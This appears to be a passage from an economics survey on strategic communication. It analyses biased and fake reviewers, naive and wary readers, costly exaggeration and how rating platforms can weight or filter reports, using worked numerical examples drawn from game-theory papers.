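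Their method also rejects some combinations that satisfy Definition 1. One is the uninformative equilibrium, in which all users write what suits their bias and the site publishes 0.3 regardless. This equilibrium exists for every N. Hao and Duan measure loss at the worst equilibrium, so by their standard the loss is 0.21 however many users report.

### Why purely biased reports carry no information

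With a single report, no other arrangement would work. Suppose the site's estimate is higher after one report than after the other. Every upward-biased user then sends the report that leads to the higher estimate, whatever they saw, and every downward-biased user sends the other one. The report therefore reveals only the writer's bias. Bias doesn't depend on quality, so the site should estimate 0.3 after either report, which contradicts the assumption that its estimates differ.

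Giving users more messages to choose from doesn't help. Even if they can give one to five stars or write whatever they like, upward-biased users still send a message that produces the highest estimate, and downward-biased users send one that produces the lowest. Neither group's choice depends on quality, so both estimates must again equal the prior.

Lipnowski and Ravid prove a general version for a sender who wants the same thing whatever the truth is and whose preferences the receiver knows. In equilibrium, every message this sender uses must give the same payoff, since otherwise the sender would use only the better one. If a user wants the highest possible estimate, all the messages they use must therefore lead to the same estimate. With two quality levels, this means the probability of high quality is the same after each message, so the messages carry no information. The theorem doesn't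 directly cover users with hidden biases, but the argument above applies the same reasoning to each bias type separately.

Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, reach the same conclusion for a receiver with squared-error loss and a sender who always wants a higher action. Such a receiver has only one best action for any belief. If two messages led to different actions, the sender would choose the one that led to the higher action in every state. Every equilibrium of the one-off game is therefore uninformative. In a repeated game where the truth eventually comes out, the threat of ignoring future messages can sustain honesty, though Kivinen and Kuzmics point out that both sides would want to end the punishment once it began.

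The argument for a single report depends on bias being equally common among reviewers of good and poor hotels. Suppose 60% of the reviewers of good hotels are upward-biased, but only 40% of those of poor hotels. If everyone writes what suits their bias, 180 good hotels and 280 poor ones get a "high". The site should then put the probability that a hotel is good at 180/460, or 0.39, after a "high" and 120/540, or 0.22, after a "low". This is an equilibrium in which reports are informative although nobody reports honestly, because a hotel with an upward-biased reviewer is more likely to be good. This doesn't work if upward-biased reviewers are more common at poor hotels, as the evidence on purchased Amazon reviews suggests, because praise that revealed its writer's bias would lower the estimate, and upward-biased users would avoid it.

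With several reports, the argument needs one more idea, which is that evidence from independent observers multiplies. Suppose each user judges a hotel correctly 80% of the time, makes mistakes independently of the others, and has a bias unrelated to the others' biases. Then:

1. Suppose one user's reports carry some information, so that this user is more likely to write "high" about a good hotel than about a poor one. (If it is the other way round, exchange the two words.)
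2. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the hotel is good equal the prior odds multiplied by one factor for each report. The factor for a report is the probability that its writer would send it about a good hotel, divided by the probability that they would send it about a poor one.
3. For this user, the factor is above 1 for a "high" and below 1 for a "low". A "high" therefore produces a higher estimate than a "low" whatever the other users write.
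4. If the user is upward-biased, they will always write "high". If they are downward-biased, they will always write "low". What they saw makes no difference.
5. The user is then equally likely to write "high" about good and poor hotels, which contradicts the first step. No user's reports can carry information.

The next table illustrates the third step. Suppose the site believed three such users were honest. A "high" from any of them would multiply the odds by 4, and a "low" would divide them by 4.

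| What the other two wrote | Estimate if the third writes "low" | Estimate if the third writes "high" |
|---|---|---|
| Both "low" | 0.007 | 0.10 |
| One of each | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| Both "high" | 0.63 | 0.96 |

An upward-biased user doesn't need to guess what the others wrote, because "high" is better in every row. The argument holds for any number of users and any mix of biases, even if users with the same bias behave differently or choose their reports at random. So in an equilibrium of this game, the site still has its prior of 0.3 and its loss of 0.21 after a thousand purely biased reports.

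Having many reporters can also fail to reveal the truth when they are far less biased. *Communication with Multiple Senders* (Chen, 2025) studies senders who share the same aims. Each has a noisy observation and votes to approve or reject a proposal before a receiver makes the final decision. Everyone agrees about very good and very bad proposals, but in some intermediate cases the receiver wants the proposal and the senders do not. A sender's vote matters only when it tips the receiver's decision. In a large group, senders would infer so much about the proposal from being in that position that they would stop using their own observations. Chen proves that, as a result, each message conveys almost nothing as the group grows, and the receiver never fully learns the truth. Earlier work by Levit and Malenko and by Battaglini had found that large groups could report almost truthfully if there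 were no such intermediate cases and the conflict was mild enough. At some moderate levels of conflict, even a tiny probability of an intermediate case is enough to end all communication in a large group.

### Three reviewers who never make mistakes

There is an exception if at least three users all see the quality perfectly, as in Hao and Duan's game. Suppose all of them report honestly and the site believes the majority. A single user who lies is outvoted and gains nothing, so honesty is a best response for users of either bias, and the site learns the quality with no loss.

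For this to be an equilibrium, the site must also have reason to believe the majority when reports conflict. Honest users who never make mistakes never disagree, so Bayes' rule doesn't determine what the site should believe after a disagreement. The site can reasonably suppose that one user lied and the others did not. *Competition in Costly Talk* (2021) traces this principle to Bagwell and Ramey, who called beliefs "unprejudiced" if the receiver doesn't suspect several senders of deviating when a single deviation would explain the reports.

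Two reviewers are not enough if their biases are hidden. Suppose one writes "high" and the other "low", and the site publishes some estimate r. To remove the temptation to lie, r must be 0 if the hotel is poor and the liar is upward-biased, but 1 if the hotel is good and the liar is downward-biased, so no single estimate works for both cases. The problem is easier when the receiver knows the biases. Ambrus and Takahashi (2008), in *Multi-sender cheap talk with restricted state spaces*, show that two perfectly informed senders with biases in the same direction can always reveal everything. For instance, if the site knew that both reviewers were upward-biased, it could publish the lower of two conflicting reports, and neither could gain by exaggerating. But full revelation is impossible when the range of possible qualities is limited and the two biases are large and opposed.

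The exception for three reviewers is fragile because each reviewer is only indifferent between honesty and lying, so any chance that a report will matter gives a biased reviewer a reason to lie. Suppose the three reviewers are right 99% of the time. For about 2% of hotels, one of the other two makes a mistake, so they disagree. If the site thinks everyone is honest, the third report then decides whether it publishes 0.004 or 0.98. An upward-biased reviewer who saw a poor hotel will write "high" in case this is one of those hotels, since they lose nothing by trying. The argument from multiplying odds then applies again, and no informative equilibrium remains. Two reviewers could also collude to outvote the third, a case Hao and Duan leave to future work.

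Research on richer scales of quality reaches mixed conclusions about whether full revelation is possible when senders observe quality with error. Lu (2017), in *Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games*, finds that it isn't if equilibria have to withstand a broad range of beliefs about those errors. Ambrus and Lu (2013), in *Almost Fully Revealing Cheap Talk with Imperfectly Informed Senders*, show that if the range of possible qualities is large enough, some equilibria come arbitrarily close to full revelation as the errors become small. A site that rates hotels only as good or poor lacks the range this second result requires.

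### When a biased reporter has more than one thing to report

A purely biased reporter can still be informative about a comparison. Suppose one person owns two of the hotels, each with an independent 0.3 chance of being good, and wants a traveller to book one of them but doesn't care which. If he names the better one, choosing at random when they are equal, the traveller should give the named hotel a 0.51 chance of being good and the other a 0.09 chance. The owner has no reason to lie, since the traveller would give whichever hotel he named the same 0.51 chance. The average loss over the two hotels falls from 0.21 to 0.166, even though everyone knows he would recommend his hotels regardless of their quality.

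The example is a small version of one that Lipnowski and Ravid take from Chakraborty and Harbaugh, in which a seller has several products and wants to sell any one of them. Lipnowski and Ravid show that the seller can do no better through cheap talk than to tell the buyer which product is best.

A sender who prefers one option can still be informative, but has to weaken the message that recommends it. Lipnowski and Ravid imagine a think tank advising a lawmaker who can enact reform 1, reform 2 or neither. Exactly one reform is good, with equal odds for each, and the lawmaker will enact a reform only if it has at least a 3/4 chance of being good. The think tank's payoff is 2 from reform 2, 1 from reform 1 and 0 from neither. If the lawmaker always followed its advice, the think tank would recommend reform 2 every time.

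In the equilibrium they construct, the think tank recommends reform 2 whenever that reform is good and also one third of the time when it is not. A recommendation of reform 2 therefore has a 3/4 chance of being right, which leaves the lawmaker indifferent, and the lawmaker enacts it half the time. The think tank expects a payoff of 1 from either recommendation, so it has no reason to prefer one. If it could commit to a rule for its advice, it could raise its expected payoff to 5/3.

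That solution isn't available for a single hotel rating, because a platform with squared-error loss always has one best estimate, while the lawmaker can be indifferent between two choices and alternate between them. Lipnowski and Ravid consider a think tank with only one reform to promote and find that neither side does better than it would without communication. They show that with three or more quality levels, the sender can always convey some information, but it may not change what the receiver does. An owner who wanted only a high average rating could tell the site whether his hotel was middling or at one of the two extremes, as long as both answers led to the same average.

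## How do biased reporters write when they can hide among honest ones?

When some reviewers are honest, a biased one can try to pass as one of them. If a site accepts only "high" and "low", an upward-biased reporter gains little by trying, because "high" is the only report that can help him. On a finer scale, he can choose between a perfect rating, which is the strongest endorsement, and a slightly lower one, which readers may find easier to believe.

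Suppose ratings can take any value from 0 to 1, and an item's quality is equally likely to lie anywhere in that range. Honest reviewers observe the quality exactly and report it. A share b of reviewers are fakes, who have never tried the item and want readers to estimate its quality as highly as possible. Readers know b but can't tell who wrote a given review. Without any review, their best estimate is 0.5 and their loss is 1/12, or about 0.083, compared with 0.21 in the hotel example, where every hotel was worth either 0 or 1.

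### Why the fakes do not all give the top rating

Fakes have to spread out their ratings, so that each rating they use still comes partly from honest reviewers. Suppose every fake gave a rating of exactly 1. Almost no item has that quality, so honest reviewers would almost never give that rating, and readers would conclude that a fake had written it and keep their estimate at 0.5. A fake who wrote 0.99 instead would pass for an honest reviewer and raise the estimate to 0.99. The same problem would arise if the fakes all gave 0.99 or any other single rating.

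Every rating the fakes use must lead readers to the same estimate, t, since otherwise the fakes would switch to the ratings that led to the highest estimate. If no fake used a particular rating above t, readers would take it literally, and a fake would gain by using it. A rating below t could not bring the estimate up to t even if readers believed it. The fakes therefore use every rating above t and none below, and readers interpret each rating above t as t.

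Let f(m) be the density of fakes at rating m. For every 1 − b honest reviewers who give that rating, there are b × f(m) fakes. The honest reviewers' items have quality m, and the fakes' items have an average quality of 0.5, so the estimate equals t when

[(1 − b)m + b f(m)/2] / [(1 − b) + b f(m)] = t.

Solving for the density gives

f(m) = (1 − b)(m − t) / [b(t − 1/2)].

The density is zero at t and rises steadily to its highest value at a rating of 1. It has to add up to 1 over the range from t to 1, which gives

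b(2t − 1) = (1 − b)(1 − t)².

The solution is t = 1/(1 + √b). The share of all reviews that lie above t is √b.

| Share of fakes (b) | Threshold (t) | Reviews above t, per 1,000 | Fakes among them | Loss | Loss if readers could spot every fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.76 | 316 | 100 | 0.019 | 0.008 |
| 0.2 | 0.69 | 447 | 200 | 0.032 | 0.017 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 707 | 500 | 0.057 | 0.042 |

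In the first row, 216 honest reviews are above 0.76, and their items have an average quality of 0.88. The 100 fake reviews are of items with an average quality of 0.5. Together the 316 items average 0.76, as required for readers' estimates to be correct.

A fake review contains no information about the item, so a reader who could spot every fake would still lose something. When one reviewer in ten is a fake, the loss more than doubles if the fakes can hide among honest reviewers. Even if only 1% of reviewers are fakes, t is 0.91, and readers can't tell the best-rated tenth of reviews apart.

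Fakes have less reason to spread out their ratings on a coarse scale, because many honest reviewers give the top rating. Suppose quality has five equally common levels and reviewers give one to five stars. If at most one reviewer in six is a fake, every fake gives five stars. If 200 of 1,000 reviewers are fakes, about 187 of the fakes give five stars and 13 give four. With only two possible ratings, all the fakes give the higher one, as in the earlier hotel calculations.

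*Persuasive communication when the sender's incentives are uncertain* (Jindapon and Oyarzun, 2013) analyzes a similar game, in which a buyer accepts or rejects a recommended good without knowing whether the sender is neutral or biased. In the game's truth-telling equilibrium, neutral senders can communicate quality accurately only when it is low. This matches the calculation above, where readers can take a rating of 0.4 literally but must mark down a rating of 0.9, even when an honest reviewer wrote it.

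### Learning from noisy reviews

*Fake Reviews* (Glazer, Herrera and Perry, 2021) models honest reviewers who make mistakes and a site that collects reviews over time. Each item is either good or poor. An honest reviewer reports an impression between 0 and 1, and higher impressions are relatively more common with good items. A fake reviewer has no impression and chooses the rating that will most raise readers' belief that the item is good.

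They prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium. As before, the fakes use only ratings above a cutoff, give higher ratings more often than lower ones, and leave readers with the same belief after every rating above the cutoff. Their example has one fake for every three honest reviewers and a cutoff of 2/3, which matches the formula above for b = 1/4. An honest impression of 2/3 is twice as likely at a good hotel as at a poor one. With the hotel site's prior of 0.3, any rating above 2/3 therefore doubles the odds that the hotel is good from 3:7 to 6:7, which raises the probability to 0.46.

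Readers learn something from every review as long as some reviewers are honest, because fake reviewers rate good and poor hotels the same way. The next table applies the example to the hotel site and gives the average probability, after one review, that a hotel is good.

| | Average for good hotels | Average for poor hotels | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.210 |
| One review, a quarter of reviewers fake | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.181 |
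| One review, no fakes | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.145 |

The fakes slow learning. One review in four is fake, yet the fakes remove more than half of the reduction in loss that a review would otherwise bring. Glazer and colleagues also prove that readers learn more as the share of honest reviewers rises, even though readers then become more trusting and the fakes respond by concentrating on higher ratings.

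The result extends to many reviews because the fakes' strategy doesn't depend on readers' prior belief. If one rating is better news than another for an optimistic reader, it is also better news for a pessimistic one. Earlier reviews change only what readers believe before they see the next one, so a fake has no reason to write differently because of them. Glazer and colleagues show, by working back from the final period, that fakes behave in every period as they would in a single one, even if they can post again and care about the future.

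The uniqueness of the equilibrium depends on fakes not knowing what an honest reviewer would have reported. If they knew, there could also be an uninformative equilibrium, in which fakes give good items the ratings that honest reviewers give poor ones, and the reverse, so that the two groups' ratings cancel out. The analysis also assumes that the share of fakes is fixed and known. Glazer and colleagues note that if readers were still learning that share, a fake who planned to post often might also try to convince them that fakes were rare.

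Reviewers may also differ in expertise. Lahr and Winkelmann (2019), in *Fake Experts*, study a receiver who hears from several advisers and doesn't know which of them share the receiver's aims. The receiver would like to give the best-informed advisers the most weight, but that also gives the most weight to any biased adviser in their position. As uncertainty about motives grows, having some advisers who are much better informed than others stops being an advantage. The receiver then does best by counting votes and acting once enough advisers agree.

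### Why editing the reviews backfires

Glazer and colleagues prove that no rule for filtering or combining ratings leaves readers better informed than publishing every rating as it arrives. In their model, the platform can commit in advance to any such rule, such as deleting extreme ratings or merging several ratings into one label, and both readers and fake reviewers know the rule.

For example, suppose a tenth of reviewers are fakes, quality is again spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the site replaces every rating above 0.5 with the label "recommended". Of 1,000 reviews, 450 honest ones get the label, and the items they describe have an average quality of 0.75. All 100 fake reviews get it too, because the fakes choose ratings above 0.5. Readers then estimate a recommended item's quality at 0.70, so the fakes are less persuasive than they were without the label, when they could raise the estimate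 to 0.76. But readers can no longer distinguish a 0.55 from a 0.75, and before the label only honest reviewers gave those ratings. As a result, the loss rises from 0.019 to 0.023.

Merging only the ratings above 0.76 would change nothing, because readers already interpret all of them as 0.76. Deleting the highest ratings doesn't help either, since readers who know the rule can tell that a withheld rating was high. In general, merging ratings averages their meanings, so it can't add useful distinctions, and the fakes adapt to whatever labels remain.

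This theorem applies to a platform that sees only the ratings. Glazer and colleagues mention that Yelp filters out 16% of restaurant reviews, but their result would count against that policy only if Yelp judged reviews by their ratings alone. A site that also knows who paid for a room can tell some fake reviews from guests' reviews, and the theorem doesn't rule out a benefit from using that information. It also doesn't cover policies that reduce the number of fake reviews.

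### Readers who take ratings at face value

*Fake reviews and naive consumers* (Knapp, 2026) adds naive readers, who believe whatever rating they see. Wary readers know that some reviews are fake and use Bayes' rule to discount them. Each reader compares the item with an alternative whose value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and buys the item if it seems at least as good. The chance of a sale therefore equals the reader's estimate of the item's value, so a fake reviewer tries to maximize the average estimate across naive and wary readers. Under the same assumption about the alternative, the surplus a buyer loses by misjudging an item is half the squared error, so a higher loss on the measure used here also means buyers do worse.

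Knapp allows any distribution of quality with a positive, bounded density over the whole range, and assumes that fakes don't know the quality and that everyone strategic knows the shares of fakes and naive readers. The equilibrium is again unique. The fakes spread over all ratings above a threshold t, and each of those ratings gives an average estimate of t across the two groups. If v is the share of naive readers, then

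v × m + (1 − v) × (wary readers' estimate) = t.

The wary readers' estimate must therefore fall as the rating m rises. With no naive readers, Knapp's model reduces to Jindapon and Oyarzun's, and if quality is evenly spread, the threshold is again 1/(1 + √b).

The next table shows what happens as awareness rises, with quality spread evenly and 20% of reviewers fake.

| Share of naive readers | Threshold (t) | Average fake rating | Wary estimate after a rating of 1 | Loss to a naive reader | Loss to a wary reader |
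|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.062 | 0.027 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.057 | 0.030 |
| 25% | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.053 | 0.032 |
| Almost none | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.049 | 0.032 |

When most readers are naive, fake reviewers target them with ratings close to 1. Wary readers can then identify most fake reviews and still trust an honest rating of 0.85. As more readers become wary, fake reviewers need to persuade them too, so they give more moderate ratings. Readers who remain naive benefit, because the fake ratings they believe are less exaggerated. Those who were already wary do slightly worse, because fake reviewers now hide among a wider range of honest reviews.

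An awareness campaign also helps the people it makes wary, and this is the largest effect in this example. The average loss over all readers falls from 0.053 when 75% are naive to 0.032 when almost none are. Knapp proves that a small increase in awareness helps readers overall when nearly everyone is naive and when nearly everyone is wary. The evidence between these extremes is numerical and covers a variety of quality distributions.

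The assumption about quality matters most at the top of the scale. If very good items are rare, few honest reviewers give ratings near 1, so fakes who rate that high have few honest reviews to hide among. Knapp works through a case in which the density of quality falls steadily to zero at 1. In that case, if half of readers are naive and more than about 18% of reviewers are fakes, some fakes stop trying to persuade wary readers and give a rating of exactly 1.

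Knapp also adds negative fakes, who want the estimate to be low. They spread over ratings at the bottom of the scale and never use the same ratings as the positive fakes. Suppose all readers are wary, 10% of reviewers are positive fakes, and another 10% are negative fakes. Readers then treat every rating above 0.75 as 0.75 and every rating below 0.25 as 0.25, and can take the ratings in between literally. Each group of fakes can ignore how the other will write, since only the ratio of honest reviewers to fakes of its own kind matters to it. Awareness affects naive and wary readers in the same way as before.

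Some evidence fits Knapp's account but does not test it directly. He cites Blau and colleagues, who found that short sellers, generally more sophisticated than the average investor, bet against companies whose managers sounded unusually optimistic on earnings calls. He also suggests that Amazon's labels for verified purchases may have made shoppers more wary and fake reviews more moderate, but he could not test this because it is unclear when Amazon introduced the labels.

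### Why honest reviewers may understate quality

An honest reviewer may help readers more by rating an excellent item lower than it deserves. Suppose half of readers are naive and a fifth of reviewers are fakes, so that t is 0.80, and she has found an item of quality 1. If she writes 1, naive readers estimate its quality correctly, but wary readers suspect a fake and estimate only 0.60, so the average squared error is 0.079. If she writes 0.80, both groups believe her and estimate 0.80, which lowers the error to 0.039.

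The same comparison holds for any quality m above t. After a truthful rating, wary readers' estimate is too low by (m − t)/(1 − v). They are a share 1 − v of readers, so the average squared error is (m − t)²/(1 − v). If the honest reviewer writes t instead, everyone's estimate is too low by m − t, and the error is (m − t)². Understating is therefore better whenever there are both naive and wary readers. Without naive readers the two errors are equal, and Glazer and colleagues find that readers then do best if honest reviewers tell the truth. Morris's advisers also distort honest advice, but they do so to protect their future reputation, which is not a motive for Knapp's reviewer because she writes only one review.

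In Knapp's equilibrium, these strategic honest reviewers tell the truth about items below the threshold and give every better item exactly the threshold rating. Fakes then give that rating more often because it has become more credible. If nearly all honest reviewers are strategic, hardly anyone gives a rating above the threshold, and the high ratings that deceive naive readers disappear. When quality is spread evenly, the outcome is the same as if every reader were wary. Knapp concludes that a campaign could succeed by reaching reviewers, even if it never reaches the most naive readers.

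This holds only if the share of naive readers is below (1 − √b)/(1 + √b), where b is the share of reviewers who are fakes. That limit is 52% when a tenth of reviewers are fakes, 38% when a fifth are and 17% when half are. Above it, a fake can gain by writing 1 just to influence the naive readers, and some do. The result also requires honest reviewers to know how wary readers will interpret each rating, which hotel guests probably don't.

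### When the displayed rating earns a reward

In Knapp's model, wary readers trust a rating of 1 less than a rating of 0.85, because naive readers take ratings at face value, which gives fake reviewers a reason to post higher ones. A badge or a better place in search results for a high rating can have the same effect even when every reader is wary. Nguyen works out when this makes a higher rating less credible than a lower one.

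In Nguyen's model, sellers can pay to inflate their ratings. A seller's gain has two parts: one that depends on how likely buyers think it is that the seller is good, and a reward for displaying a particular rating. Nguyen proves that a higher rating is always more credible than the one just below it unless it carries a larger reward. Suppose 5.0 carried no more reward than 4.9 and were no more credible. Inflating a rating to 4.9 would then cost less than inflating it to 5.0 and bring at least as large a gain, so nobody would inflate to 5.0. Only sellers who had honestly earned 5.0 would display it, which would make it more credible than 4.9 and contradict the assumption.

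A larger reward makes a reversal possible but doesn't guarantee one. Nguyen shows that a bonus for the top rating causes a reversal if the bonus is large enough and sellers who honestly earn the second-highest rating are better than average. The average matters because a large bonus lowers the top rating's credibility to about that level.

In Nguyen's numerical example, half of the sellers are good, and honest ratings run from 4.4 to 5.0 in steps of 0.1. A bonus of 1 equals what a seller would gain if buyers went from being certain the seller was poor to being certain the seller was good.

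| | Probability good at 4.9 | Probability good at 5.0 | Sellers displaying 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest ratings | 0.81 | 0.83 | 12% |
| Inflation, no bonus | 0.68 | 0.79 | 16% |
| Bonus of 2 at 5.0 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 50% |
| Bonus of 16 at 5.0 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 93% |

The reversal first appears at a bonus of about 0.65. At a bonus of 2, it nearly vanishes if sellers care 2.2 times as much about buyers' beliefs, because more sellers with lower honest ratings then inflate their ratings to 4.9 and dilute that rating too.

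A badge for reaching some lower rating, such as 4.8, can also cause a reversal. Nguyen's sufficient condition for this, when the badge is valuable enough, is

R < s × k.

R is the share of good sellers whose honest rating is at or below the badge threshold, divided by the corresponding share of poor sellers. When everyone is honest, the rating just below the threshold is k times as common among good sellers as among poor ones. The share of sellers whose costs would keep them from inflating past the threshold, even if buyers' beliefs gave them the greatest possible reason to do so, is s. At 4.8 in the example, R is 0.56 and s × k is 0.05, so the condition fails. Yet a badge worth 2 causes a reversal, with a probability of good quality of 0.32 at 4.8 and 0.52 at 4.7, so the condition is much stricter than necessary. The second-lowest rating, however, is always more credible than the lowest,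 because some sellers honestly earn it and the only others who display it have inflated from the lowest.

Nguyen cites earlier research in which shoppers were most likely to buy products rated slightly below perfect. But Nguyen points out that prices, placement and the number of reviews could explain that pattern even if shoppers don't distrust perfect scores.

A platform could avoid reversals by tying the reward for a rating to its credibility. Nguyen considers a site that divides a fixed amount of extra exposure according to how likely sellers with each rating are to be good. A higher rating then earns more exposure only if it is more credible, and Nguyen proves that credibility rises with the rating in every equilibrium. To apply the rule, the site would need evidence of quality from outside the ratings, such as independent audits or the outcomes of complaints.

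## What if users exaggerate by degrees and exaggeration has a cost?

The fake reviewers in the previous section could post any rating for free. Lying often has a cost, and *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) lists three sources: penalties after an audit, the time and money it takes to falsify evidence, and a dislike of lying, which experiments have found even when messages are free. If a bigger lie costs more, a biased user will exaggerate only up to a point. A guest who wants to help a three-star hotel might give it four stars but not five. His report still depends on what he saw, so a platform can learn from it even if every user is biased.

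### How far a user exaggerates

Let v be a user's true experience, which the platform wants to know, and r the user's report. Both are numbers on a scale with no top or bottom, with 0 as the average experience. The platform multiplies each report by a weight w to get its estimate, so raising a report by 1 raises the estimate by w. The user gains b for each unit by which the estimate rises. This motive b is positive for someone who wants a higher estimate, negative for someone who wants a lower one and zero for an honest reporter. Distorting the report costs c(r − v)²/2, so the user chooses r to maximize

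b·w·r − c(r − v)²/2.

Raising the report slightly brings a gain of b·w per unit and costs c(r − v) per unit. The user stops where the two are equal, which gives

r = v + b·w/c.

Users exaggerate more when they have a stronger motive, when the platform gives reports more weight and when exaggeration has a lower cost. The amount doesn't depend on v, so two guests with the same motive add the same amount to their reports even if one had a good experience and the other had a bad one.

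Now suppose that motives average zero and are unrelated to experience. The weight that minimizes expected squared error is the covariance of v and r divided by the variance of r. The covariance is Var(v), because the exaggeration is unrelated to v. The variance of r is Var(v) plus the variance of the exaggeration, so

w = Var(v) / [Var(v) + w²Var(b)/c²].

The weight appears on both sides because users respond to the weight they expect, which in equilibrium is the weight the platform uses. If Var(v), Var(b) and c all equal 1, the equation becomes w³ + w = 1, and w is 0.68. A user with a motive of 1 then adds 0.68 to his report. The platform's loss is 0.318, compared with 1 if it ignored reports. The loss would also be 1 if the platform took reports at face value, because users would exaggerate more if their reports got full weight.

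### A known bias and an unknown one

If motives have an average of m instead of zero, the average exaggeration is m·w/c, and the platform can subtract that amount from every report. If every user has a motive of exactly 1, the platform knows that every report is 1 too high, subtracts 1 and learns each experience perfectly. If half of the users have a motive of 1 and the other half −1, the motives are equally strong, but the platform doesn't know whether to subtract or add, and its loss is 0.318.

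The next table compares these two kinds of bias for different shares of users with a motive. Everyone else is honest, and Var(v) and c are still 1.

| Share with a motive | Weight, half push each way | Loss, half push each way | Weight, all push up | Loss, all push up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.92 | 0.078 | 0.93 | 0.072 |
| 50% | 0.77 | 0.229 | 0.85 | 0.152 |
| 90% | 0.70 | 0.304 | 0.93 | 0.072 |
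| 100% | 0.68 | 0.318 | 1 | 0 |

When biased users push in both directions, Var(b) equals their share, so the loss rises as more users are biased. When they all push up, the variance is the share multiplied by one minus the share. It is largest when half of the users are biased and falls to zero when all of them are, so a platform does as well with 90% biased users as with 10%. In the earlier hotel example, the platform learned almost nothing when 90% of reviewers were biased, because biased reviewers wrote "high" regardless of quality. Here, biased users add a fixed amount to what they saw, so their reports still depend on quality.

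The model comes from accounting. In *Reporting Bias*, Fischer and Verrecchia (2000) studied a manager who reports a company's earnings to investors who don't know how much the manager would gain from a higher or lower share price. They found that share prices respond less to reported earnings when the manager loses less by biasing the report or when investors are less certain of the manager's aims. Investors who are less certain also subtract less for the average bias, because they give the report less weight and the manager therefore has less reason to distort it.

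Lecture slides by Nguyen (2015) give their equations, which match the ones above except that the manager also observes the company's value with some error. The variance of that error adds to the denominator of the formula for w. If this variance equals Var(v) = 1, the weight is 0.45 and the loss is 0.547. Without any motive to exaggerate, the loss would still be 0.5, so strategic bias adds only 0.047. Noisy observations already lead the reader to rely less on reports, which gives reporters less reason to exaggerate.

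Fischer and Verrecchia also found that managers benefit on average from being able to bias their reports if the variance of their motives is greater than the square of the mean. When every user has a motive of 1, each incurs a cost of 1/2 to exaggerate and the platform subtracts all of the exaggeration, so users would be better off if none of them could exaggerate. But a user who stopped alone would do worse, because the platform would still subtract 1 from his honest report.

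### When the scale has a top

In Kartik's model, the receiver knows the sender's bias, and the scale of possible claims is bounded. Almost every sender exaggerates, and the receiver allows for it. A sender has to inflate his claim to distinguish himself from people with slightly worse news, but near the top of the scale there is no room left to do so. Kartik proves that the receiver can't learn everything, however costly lying is, as long as telling the truth would minimize costs for the sender with the best possible news. In the equilibria he concentrates on, senders below some cutoff reveal their news through inflated claims, while all those above it make the highest claim.

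For example, suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, every user wants the highest possible estimate, and every user would exaggerate by 0.1 if the scale had no top. Kartik's construction then gives these reports:

| True quality | Report | Platform's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Above 0.84 | 1 | 0.92 |

The platform can work out the true quality of every item up to 0.84, but it can't distinguish between items above that cutoff because their users all write 1. At the cutoff, a user is indifferent between writing 0.94, which reveals the item's quality, and writing 1, which has a higher cost but raises the platform's estimate to 0.92. Nobody writes anything between 0.94 and 1. If the cost of lying is one-fifth as large, so that users would exaggerate by 0.5 on an unlimited scale, everyone whose item is above 0.30 writes 1, and 70% of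 items get the top rating.

In the previous section, readers couldn't distinguish the best-rated items because fake reviewers were mixed in with honest ones. Here every reviewer exaggerates, and readers can't distinguish those items because reports can't go above the top of the scale. Kartik shows that reports approach the truth as the cost of lying becomes very high. When that cost approaches zero, reports reveal little more than which broad group an item belongs to, as in Crawford and Sobel's cheap-talk model.

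In a laboratory experiment, de Haan, Offerman and Sloof (2011) let senders use free messages, spend money to make their messages more credible, or do both. Senders preferred free messages. Communication through free messages tended to break down only when senders' interests moved further from the receiver's, and senders with high values then began to spend money. Kartik's assumption that lying is costly best fit their behavior.

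### What happens when the stakes rise

*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies signals that mix a person's natural action, which is what they would do if nobody were drawing conclusions from it, with their gaming ability, which is how easily they can push the action higher. As the incentive to take a higher action grows, observers learn more about gaming ability and less about natural actions. In the review model, v is the natural action, and variation in b plays the same role as variation in gaming ability.

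They also found that when more observers can see people's actions, the existing observers can become less well informed. Suppose a second site starts using the same reviews in the same way as the first, so users gain twice as much from exaggerating. With all the constants at 1, the equation for the weight becomes 4w³ + w = 1. The first site's weight falls from 0.68 to 0.50 and its loss rises from 0.318 to 0.5, although it changed nothing itself. Exaggeration now accounts for half the variation in reports instead of about a third.

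Reducing the number of biased users can also make those who remain exaggerate more. If the share of biased users falls from 100% to 10%, with half pushing each way, the weight rises from 0.68 to 0.92, and so does the amount by which each remaining biased user exaggerates. Total distortion still falls in this example. In Gans and Kominers's *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank*, making a measure partly harder to game can increase gaming overall. This happens when the measure sets a price, such as a wage or the terms of a loan, and gameable variation dominates it, because trust in the measure then grows faster than its exposure to gaming falls. It doesn't happen when the measure ranks people for a fixed number of places.

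### Why a platform might give reports too little weight

So far, the platform has always used the weight that is best for the reports it receives. It can do better by binding itself to a lower weight, because users then exaggerate less. Frankel and Kartik (2022), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, call this "underutilizing data". If the platform commits to w, its loss is

(1 − w)²Var(v) + w⁴Var(b)/c².

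The first term is the loss from underusing honest differences between reports. The second is the error from exaggeration, which grows with the fourth power of w because a higher weight makes users exaggerate more and also passes more of each exaggeration into the estimate. With all constants at 1, the loss is smallest at a weight of 0.59, where it is 0.289 instead of 0.318. If only half of users have a motive to exaggerate, again in both directions, the best weight to commit to is 0.68 instead of 0.77, and the loss falls from 0.229 to 0.209. If only 10% have a motive, the loss falls just from 0.078 to 0.074.

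Frankel and Kartik explain the gain by considering a small cut in the weight. At 0.68, the platform is already making the best use of the reports it gets, so a slightly lower weight does almost no harm, and it makes the reports more accurate. Lowering the weight by 0.01 removes about 0.0064 of the loss by reducing exaggeration and adds only 0.0004 by using the reports imperfectly. They prove that the best weight to commit to is always below the equilibrium weight, or below all the positive equilibrium weights if there are several. When motives are unrelated to quality, the best weight is at least about 79% of the equilibrium weight.

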